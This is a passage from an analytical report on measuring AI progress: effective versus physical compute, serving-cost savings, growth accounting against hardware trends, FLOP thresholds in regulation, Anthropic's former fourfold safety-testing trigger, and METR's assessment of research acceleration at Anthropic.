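Terra's price cut matches the reported saving in serving costs, but Luna's is much larger. Even if the kernel and draft-model gains were fully separate and both applied to Luna, its cost per token would have fallen by only 30 percent. The remaining price reduction, a factor of about 3.5, must have come from savings that OpenAI didn't quantify, a lower profit margin, or both. OpenAI also began offering Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, which smaller batches could make possible without any new method.

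OpenAI also gives customers comparisons of cost per task, which include the effect of better models. It claims that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6 percent of the cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in cost in a year, close to the fastest declines Roodman found for individual benchmarks.

Investors see the company's total spending and margins, which can hide an efficiency gain. Suppose a lab earns $100 million from a service and spends $40 million on chips to provide it, for a gross margin of 60 percent. It then cuts the chip time per request by 20 percent, so each chip can serve 1.25 times as many requests and the cost of the same service falls to $32 million. If the lab keeps its prices, the margin rises to 68 percent. If it instead cuts prices by 20 percent and sells the same amount, revenue falls to $80 million and the margin stays at 60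 percent.

Based on Anthropic's share filing, cutting the cost of serving customers by a fifth in the first half of 2026 would have saved the company about $480 million and raised its total capacity by about 6 percent. But without a breakdown of chips by use, an investor who saw serving costs fall relative to revenue couldn't tell whether the cause was better software, cheaper chips or higher prices. Such an efficiency gain would not change a capacity figure in gigawatts, which OpenAI often uses.

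Company updates can also mix software and hardware gains. OpenAI's September update reported the 20 percent saving alongside results for Jalapeño, its first custom chip. OpenAI said that on the InferenceX benchmark, Jalapeño at its peak generated 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems in the comparison. The 20 percent saving applies to chips OpenAI already has, whereas the company plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of the year, according to the Tribune.

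### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when a new model needed a full set of safety tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments on catastrophic risks, required a comprehensive assessment for any model "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. A model met that description if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, as measured by automated tests in risk-relevant subjects, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its abilities.

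Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training using a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Its policy described how to do this as "an open research question". For gains made after pre-training, Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for them.

The choice of scaling curve could decide whether a model needed the tests. If a new model's reducible loss is 20 percent below the baseline's, its effective compute is 4.3 times the baseline's with the exponent from the original Chinchilla fit, but 3.5 times with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponent. Only the first figure is over the fourfold threshold. The threshold also corresponds to a small change in loss. For a model like Chinchilla, four times the compute lowers total loss by less than 2 percent.

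Anthropic stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach the fourfold threshold, despite its gains over Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* describes the new model as better than Opus, as well as faster and cheaper to run. On an internal test of fixing and extending software, it solved 64 percent of the problems, against 38 percent for Opus.

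The two claims are compatible. Better post-training can raise coding scores sharply with little effect on the loss of the underlying model. How the company treated overtraining may also have mattered. A faster, cheaper model is often a smaller one trained on more data, and the two conventions for such models can give results that differ several-fold. Outsiders could not check the claim without knowing which convention the company followed.

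Anthropic has since dropped the trigger. It replaced the policy's structure in February 2026, and under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also analyses a publicly released model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Some powerful internal models require such an analysis within 30 days. None of these timing rules depends on a compute multiplier.

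The change makes sense because the old trigger was hard to measure, though it replaces a number with the company's judgement. In practice, the time limit may also have been reached before the compute limit. The current policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". At 9-fold a year, effective compute would quadruple in about seven and a half months.

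That example illustrates a different threshold, for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible major cause. Doubling the speed means two years of progress in one, so the 9-fold scaleup becomes 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still grew only 3-fold, methods would have to improve 27-fold in the year. Anthropic uses effective compute only to explain the idea and intends to judge this by overall capabilities.

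### Training compute in law

Lawmakers have mostly used physical compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act and a now-defunct executive order by US President Biden set thresholds in training FLOP, above which a model faces extra scrutiny. Catch-up progress weakens such thresholds. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU Act's threshold as adopted, using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP a year later.

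In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that training compute has also become a worse guide to capability because labs have changed how they train models. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Labs have since found other training stages that improve capability much more per operation. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so it would barely have raised the total FLOP count.

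Other compute may not be counted at all. When a lab distils a model, the compute used to train the teacher model usually isn't counted. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from text generated by other models, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training run. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate such synthetic data, but Biden's executive order did not. According to the essay, the compute for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, also goes uncounted.

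Tools such as web search make a model more capable without additional training FLOP, and savings in serving can have a similar effect. If a lab halves the chip time per token, its model can use twice as many reasoning tokens for the same total chip time. This may improve the model's answers without changing its recorded training compute.

A regulator could account for better pre-training methods by lowering the threshold every year, but the effect would depend heavily on the rate. At 3-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 10²⁴ in two years. At 16-fold, it would fall to about 4 × 10²², low enough to cover a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Many small developers would then face rules designed for the largest labs. According to the Epoch AI essay, periodic updates could account for better pre-training alone, but probably not for the newer training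 stages, whose effects nobody understands well enough.

The case for keeping physical compute as a measure is that an auditor can check it. A lab decides roughly how much to use before training starts, an auditor can examine the records afterwards, and a FLOP means the same thing at every company. The auditor can also compare an estimate based on parameters and tokens with one based on chip time and utilisation. The two estimates agreed fairly well for Reflection's Beam.

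To verify a lab's effective compute figure, an auditor would need the reference method, its fitted scaling curve and a rule for overtrained models, and would have to redo some of the training runs. Labs consider much of this information a trade secret. They would also want a large multiplier when raising money and a small one when trying to avoid a safety test, and could often get either by changing the baseline.

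Physical compute works better as a first screen than effective compute would. The most capable models will probably still come from the developers that spend the most on compute, so a FLOP threshold can identify which models to examine closely. It can't show how capable those models are, or identify a small developer with much better methods. Regulators would need capability tests for both, and the Epoch AI essay suggests combining these tests with compute thresholds.

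### What a checkable report would contain

An efficiency claim can be useful without a full audit of effective compute. To estimate how much capacity a saving adds, an outsider needs a baseline, the share of the lab's chips involved, evidence that quality stayed the same, and the period over which the lab measured the saving. Published cases vary in how much of this information they include.

| Claim | Baseline | Share of chips | Quality | Period |
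|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% lower serving costs | not given | not given | tool for checking kernels, no results given | not given |
| OpenAI, cost for guest users more than halved | not given | not given, probably tiny | not given | one month named for the discovery, none for the measurement |
| Google, 0.7% of computing recovered | earlier scheduling, implied | all computing, not only AI chips | same jobs, implied | average, in use for over a year |
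| Google, 1% less training time | earlier kernel, implied | Gemini training | not given | not given |
| Anthropic, 52-fold faster code | fixed starting code | none, because it is a test | fixed correctness checks | model tested in April 2026 |

The baseline should be the software the lab was using on a stated date. A new model often runs badly in its first weeks, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on AMD's chips, so measuring from launch day can greatly inflate the reported improvement. For serving, the baseline also has to include the mix of requests and the speed users receive. Otherwise, gains from larger batches or shorter questions will look like gains from better software.

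Answer quality needs separate evidence because some ways of saving chip time make answers worse. OpenAI's checking tool, FpSan, helps confirm that a rewritten kernel still does its arithmetic correctly, but it can't show whether a router sends hard questions to a model that is too small. To check the routing, a lab would have to compare answers from the old and new systems on the same requests and report how often users had to try again.

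A useful claim could be short. For example, a lab might report that between March and June it cut the chip time per completed request on one model by 20 percent, with no change in speed or in scores on a fixed set of tests. It would add that the model used 40 percent of its serving chips, and that serving used 30 percent of the fleet. The saving then applies to 12 percent of all chips (0.4 × 0.3), and total capacity grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.12 × 0.2), or about 2.5 percent.

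Labs may not want to publish how they divide their chips, since competitors could learn from it. An outside reviewer could confirm the resulting capacity figure without revealing the shares behind it. Anthropic's current policy provides for a similar arrangement in safety, where external reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic forbids them to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but a reviewer could keep those secret and still state whether a claimed 20 percent saving was real.

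## Comparing efficiency gains with hardware growth

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so their contributions to its growth are awkward to compare. If physical compute grows 5-fold in a year and methods become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold, or by 1,400 percent. The separate increases of 400 and 200 percent add up to only 600 percent.

### Growth accounting

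Economists face a similar problem when they divide a country's growth between capital, labour and productivity. Their method, *growth accounting*, uses logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If physical compute grows by a factor c and efficiency by a factor e, then

ln(growth in effective compute) = ln c + ln e

efficiency's share = ln e / (ln c + ln e)

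Hardware growth and efficiency gains can be compared by counting doublings. A 5-fold increase in hardware is about 2.3 doublings and a 3-fold increase in efficiency is about 1.6, so efficiency accounts for 1.6 of the 3.9 doublings in effective compute, or 41 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The table combines that rate with several published estimates of training efficiency.

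| Annual efficiency gain | Annual growth in effective compute | Efficiency's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 41% |
| 6× | 30× | 53% |
| 10× | 50× | 59% |
| 16× | 80× | 63% |
| 60× | 300× | 72% |

Efficiency's share of effective compute growth depends mostly on which efficiency estimate is used. If efficiency improves 6-fold, raising the estimate of physical compute growth from 4-fold to 6-fold lowers efficiency's share only from 56 to 50 percent.

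The last two rows also combine figures that measure different kinds of progress. The 16-fold and 60-fold estimates describe catch-up progress, while the 5-fold rate describes the largest new runs. The 6-fold estimate is a better match because it comes from record-setting models, and it implies that efficiency contributed slightly more than compute, 53 percent of the total. But its range of 1- to 50-fold allows any efficiency share from zero to 71 percent. A lab without new chips also might not have kept 53 percent of its progress, since finding better methods may itself take compute.

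### What counts as hardware growth

"Hardware growth" can refer to several quantities that grow at very different rates. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates and shows what efficiency's share would be in each case if methods improved 6-fold a year.

| Measure of hardware | Annual growth | Efficiency's share |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power of all AI chips sold so far, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 65% |
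| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 66% |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 60% |
| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 53% |
| Performance per dollar of new chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | 82% |

Growth in chip sales has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It describes this figure as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, including the 2023 surge.

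The installed stock includes chips from all earlier quarters, so its growth slows some time after sales do. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, somewhat faster than the 2.6-fold growth over the year to mid-2026.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of computing power. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of that stock would almost double every year, which can't go on indefinitely. Labs have kept up the pace partly by building bigger clusters. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a longer period, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, through both more chips and better ones.

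Labs have also trained for longer, and doubling the length of a run doubles its computation without any new hardware. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports an Epoch AI breakdown for frontier models since 2018, in which the number of chips per cluster grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold. Together these give about 3.6-fold growth a year, which doesn't explain all of the 5-fold growth since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about a quarter of the 3.6-fold growth and longer runs for nearly a third.

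Performance per dollar matters most to a lab with a fixed budget. Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Overall, the ratio rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. The calculation values the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at close to production cost, which makes their performance per dollar look higher relative to chips bought from Nvidia.

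A lab can also increase its effective compute by spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. If a lab triples its spending, gets 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar and improves its methods 6-fold, its effective compute grows about 27-fold. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for a third of that growth, more computing power per dollar for an eighth, and better methods for the rest.

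### Running and contracted capacity

OpenAI's power capacity about tripled in both 2024 and 2025, rising from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew about 4-fold a year when gains in hardware efficiency are included. Compute per watt therefore rose about 1.3-fold a year, close to the 1.34-fold that Heffernan reports for leading supercomputers.

If compute grew 4-fold and efficiency 6-fold, efficiency's share of the growth in effective compute would be 56 percent on a logarithmic scale. This is only a rough guide to OpenAI's progress in training, because the gigawatts used to measure compute also cover serving and experiments.

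Contracts for future capacity can be much larger than what a company has running. In October 2025, OpenAI and AMD announced an agreement for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Counting the whole agreement would raise OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 from 1.9 gigawatts to 7.9, although none of those AMD chips was running yet. Sales figures fall between contracts and running capacity, because a buyer may have to wait for a building and a power supply before it can run the chips it has paid for.

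### The Inference Performance Index

Peak compute is a poor guide to serving capacity, which often depends more on memory. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li then applied the index to chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, modelled capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

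The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. According to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each modelled request comes from an agent with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already stored, and the model processes about 1,000 new tokens. The estimated 4.6-fold growth over a year has a 90 percent interval of 4.2- to 5.1-fold. This interval includes uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have shipped, but not about whether the modelled workload resembles real use.

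Such long sessions take up a lot of memory. The earlier H100 example used 0.2 megabytes of attention states per token. At that rate, one agent with 262,000 tokens would need 52 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, and the model's parameters have to fit there too. SemiAnalysis adds that operators must either move stored states quickly between machines or send each conversation to the machine that already holds its states.

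Memory can greatly affect a chip's capacity, even when peak speed stays the same. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 has 25 times the modelled capacity of its H100 but only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed. The Russian article gives the GB300 8 times the capacity of Nvidia's H200, which implies that an H200 has about three times the capacity of an H100. The H200 and H100 have the same peak speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can read it faster.

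The links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, according to Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves 113 gigabytes per chip for users' conversations. A rack of 72 closely related GB300 chips has about 20.7 terabytes and needs only one copy of the model, which leaves 269 gigabytes per chip, 2.4 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the rack has 1.9 times the capacity per chip for Epoch's own workload, according to Nexithon Technologies.

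Epoch AI also checked the index against measurements with Kimi K3, in which the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If every type of chip fell short by the same proportion, the 4.6-fold growth would still be right. But older chips may fall short by less, because their software has had longer to mature. If the H200 reached 80 percent of its predicted capacity, for example, the GB300's advantage over it would shrink from 8-fold to 5-fold, and total capacity would have grown less than 4.6-fold.

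The 4.6-fold growth is a hardware gain, even though it exceeds the growth in peak operations. The index holds the workload fixed and leaves out how mature each chip's software is, so the total changes only with the number and type of chips. The index therefore can't support Nexithon Technologies' claim that the growth is partly due to serving software.

The choice of hardware measure changes estimates of software progress, because researchers often attribute to software whatever gains hardware doesn't explain. Suppose the world's chips served ten times as many agents as a year earlier, with the same model at the same speed. Software would seem to have improved 3.8-fold if hardware were measured by peak operations, but only 2.2-fold if it were measured by the index.

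Actual tests measure hardware and efficiency gains together. In AA-AgentPerf, the GB300's lead over the H200 was 41-fold per chip, compared with 8-fold in the index. The test uses shorter requests and sets speed targets, which could explain part of the gap, and tuning could explain more. Artificial Analysis warns that its own team, not Nvidia's, configured the H200, so it may have more room for improvement.

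Growth in serving capacity will probably slow. Blackwell chips made up about 73 percent of modelled agent capacity by mid-2026 but only half of peak compute, so much of the growth came from one unusually large improvement between chip generations. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, to have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

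The result also depends on the workload. In an earlier Epoch AI model, calibrated with InferenceX data, global serving capacity more than tripled each year. Estimated output at the end of 2025 ranged from 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, depending on how much text each request included.

### Gains that need both hardware and software

New chips often need new software to reach their potential. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's result to the fast links among its 72 chips, to software that spreads a model's experts across them, and to programs that use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The software helps much less without the fast links, and some of the links' benefit depends on the software.

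As with innovations in training, the shares credited to hardware and software depend on which is counted first. Suppose new software makes the old chips 1.5 times as productive, new chips are 4 times as productive with the old software, and the two together give a 12-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to only 6, so the remaining factor of 2 comes from combining them. Hardware's share of the total gain, measured in logarithms, is 56 percent if hardware is counted first and 84 percent if software is. For a lab that wants more from chips it already owns, the relevant figure is 1.5, the gain from software alone.

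Number formats cause a similar problem. An H100 can store a model's parameters in 4 bits to save memory, but it has no circuits for 4-bit multiplication, so the full speed-up requires a newer chip. It also requires software methods that keep the model accurate at 4 bits. How much of the gain is attributed to hardware depends on how researchers count operations. Epoch AI's sales data counts Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5 H100s each, although the B300 is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 at 4-bit multiplication. If a lab used that extra speed, researchers using those equivalents would attribute the gain to software. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar instead multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so doubling the speed by halving the bits does not count as an improvement.

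Some hardware gains don't come from AI chips. WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested a server with eight B300 chips on recorded coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared storage for attention states raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold, because the server had to reprocess less earlier text. WEKA sells data storage, so it has an interest in the result. If we count only AI chips as hardware, we would attribute the whole gain to software, although it required buying storage drives.

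AI systems can help design chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit for one of Google's future AI chips, and OpenAI's work with AMD in November 2026 is another example. A faster chip adds to physical compute, so the gain counts as hardware even though software helped produce it. Unlike a better kernel, a new chip design doesn't speed up the chips a lab already has.

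### Aschenbrenner's equal split

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, so they would contribute equally to a roughly 10-fold annual increase in effective compute. Between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, he expected compute to grow 100- to 1,000-fold and efficiency to improve 10- to 1,000-fold.

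His rate for compute growth was slightly low. xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 24 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so compute grew about 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been due around August 2026. Labs now publish too little for anyone to confirm whether one has taken place.

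His rate for efficiency gains is harder to judge. It was close to the 3-fold estimate for pre-training available when he wrote. The newer 6-fold estimate is higher partly because it includes post-training. He put much of post-training in a separate category called "unhobbling", along with tools and other ways of getting more from a model. Efficiency's share is 45 percent if the 3-fold estimate is paired with Grok 4's growth rate, and 53 percent if the 6-fold estimate is paired with the 5-fold trend in training compute.

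Both results are close to an equal split, but this only weakly supports the forecast, because very different rates of efficiency gain also give a nearly equal split. If compute grows 5-fold a year, any annual efficiency gain between 3-fold and 10-fold gives efficiency a share between 41 and 59 percent. Over three years, a 3-fold annual gain compounds to 27-fold, and a 10-fold annual gain to 1,000-fold.

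## Whether efficiency gains are themselves bought with compute

Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments on chips, so a lab that stopped buying hardware might also improve its efficiency more slowly. Growth accounting treats more compute and better methods as separate sources of progress, so it may attribute to efficiency some progress that was due to more compute.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, and that about $4.5 billion of it, or two thirds, went to R&D other than final training runs. The $4.5 billion is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on experiments, because it also includes other research uses such as generating synthetic data.

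Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that labs with fewer chips find it harder to run experiments. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Open models trail the leading models by only a few months, but their developers can copy methods that others have already tested. These developers' progress is therefore a poor guide to how many chips it takes to discover a method.

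### Labour and experiment compute as inputs

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a *production function*, an equation that relates inputs to output. Here the output R is the pace of software progress, and the inputs are research labour L and experiment compute X:

R = L^0.55 × X^0.45

All three equal 1 at the start. The exponents are weights that set how strongly the pace responds to each input. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling experiment compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both doubles the pace. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, guesses that researchers' output would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of R&D, which implies a labour weight of about 0.55.

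A more general equation allows for labour and chips being easier or harder to swap:

R = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The *elasticity of substitution*, 1 / (1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers who are short of chips can compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully. Below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have more ideas than they can test. The first equation has an elasticity of exactly 1.

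The table shows how much faster progress becomes if labour grows and experiment compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | 3.5 times the labour | 12 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 2.2× | 5.5× | no limit |
| 1 | 2.0× | 3.9× | no limit |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| 0 (strict complements) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an endless supply of free researchers would only about double the pace unless the lab also bought chips.

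Nobody has measured the elasticity at a frontier lab, but there is some indirect evidence. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa reasons that if coding had taken half of researchers' time and their other work were a strict bottleneck, their code output could at most have doubled. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree, and the evidence concerns two kinds of labour, not labour and chips.

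The elasticity probably also depends on how large experiments have to be. A lab can test many small changes on small models, but a method that helps mainly in large runs has to be tested at large scale. If the compute needed per experiment grows as fast as that of the largest final runs, about 5-fold a year, while a lab's total experiment compute grows 4-fold, the number of experiments it can run falls by a fifth each year, however many researchers it hires.

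### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside study of these inputs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

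METR saw much of the Anthropic data that outsiders have to estimate. Its list, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes historical figures for algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and improvements in utilisation, serving and data efficiency. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also saw training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and scores for unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests.

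Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material.

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that AECI scores have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

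The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

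The choice of models also matters. Earlier in 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that a jump in Anthropic's index with Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of a faster trend. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, noted that outside estimates put the same model on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. The three newer internal models available to METR made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

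Anthropic's own estimates rose over the same months. Its August risk report described AI as significantly speeding up research, but not yet doubling its pace, according to Benzinga (2026). The private version expressed this with less confidence. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

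The system cards Anthropic publishes with new models gave at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models. These estimates share much of the same internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

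METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then by that estimate its pace without AI would be about 1.15 times the old one if the 80 percent applies to the logarithm of the speedup, or 1.2 times if it applies to the increase itself. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

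Staff also reported much larger gains in their own productivity, averaging about 12-fold with the most capable internal model in informal Slack polls in October. METR considered this very weak evidence. If all research labour had become 12 times as productive, the first equation would give 3.9 times the old pace, which is above METR's range. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase would give 2.0 times the old pace. So either staff overestimated their speed-up or a shortage of experiment compute held back the results. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, because if compute was short, more AI labour could add only another tenth to the pace without more chips.

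Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about an earlier claim of a 4-fold gain in productivity. It takes the claim to mean that AI helps as much as having employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and considers that very unlikely.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the same statement, he promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed within weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

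### Why a faster index is not a compute multiplier

An index that rises 1.9 times as fast does not mean that methods have become 1.9 times as efficient, or that they now improve 1.9 times as fast. In the Rosetta Stone model, the annual rise in capability is

k × (ln c + ln e)

where c is the yearly growth in training compute, e is the yearly gain in efficiency, and k is the rise in capability for each unit of ln compute.

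Suppose that before October 2025 Anthropic matched the industry estimates of 5-fold growth in compute and a 6-fold gain in efficiency a year, so its effective compute grew 30-fold a year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same k, effective compute would have to grow by 30^1.9, or about 640-fold, a year. If training compute still grew 5-fold, better methods would have to provide the remaining 128-fold gain. At the ends of METR's interval, the gain required from better methods would be 33-fold and 2,700-fold.

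A 128-fold annual gain is well above the 1- to 50-fold range the Rosetta Stone study gave for record-setting models. The slope k may have changed instead. Reinforcement learning may raise scores more per operation than pre-training does, and models that reason for longer can score higher by using more compute when tested. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest to train for. To measure a multiplier, Anthropic would have to compare its old and new methods directly, using one of Davidson's two procedures.

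The calculation also raises the labour estimates. Training compute contributes part of the index's growth, and METR found no acceleration in training compute, so software progress has to speed up more than the index. In this example it speeds up 2.7-fold (ln 128 / ln 6). Under the first production function, that would take about 6 times as much effective labour if experiment compute didn't change, compared with 3.2 times for a 1.9-fold speed-up.

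### How much credit AI deserves

The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that AI gets less than half the credit when a lab scales up both research labour and experiment compute. The following example illustrates the reasoning, using the weights in the first equation and some invented growth figures.

1. A lab doubles both its effective research labour and its experiment compute, so software progress becomes twice as fast.
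2. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 45 percent of the speed-up and labour for 55 percent.
3. The lab has hired 25 percent more researchers, and AI makes each of them 1.6 times as productive. AI therefore supplies 68 percent of the increase in labour.
4. AI's share of the whole speed-up is 0.68 × 0.55, or 37 percent.

Even with no hiring, AI's share would be only 55 percent. But the same weights would give METR's 80 percent if AI raised effective labour 2.7-fold, with no hiring, and experiment compute grew by only about a third. The pace would then double. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how much each input grew, as well as its weight.

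Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows 4-fold a year. If experiment compute grew that fast, the first equation implies that progress would speed up by a factor of 1.87 each year (4^0.45), even without AI. Yet METR describes the earlier trend, over the 19 months before October 2025, with a single steady rate.

One explanation is that better methods become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ideas, so a lab needs growing inputs just to keep its pace. This effect can be included by dividing the right-hand side of the first equation by S^β, where S is the efficiency already reached and β measures how quickly research gets harder. If L and X grow at constant rates, the pace settles at a constant level. Progress would then speed up only if an input started growing faster.

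On this account, experiment compute can explain the acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before. METR has ruled out faster growth for training compute, but it lists experiment compute separately when discussing bottlenecks, so the finding may not apply to experiment compute. Tadepalli's objection is therefore strongest if Anthropic expanded its experiments much faster than its training runs.

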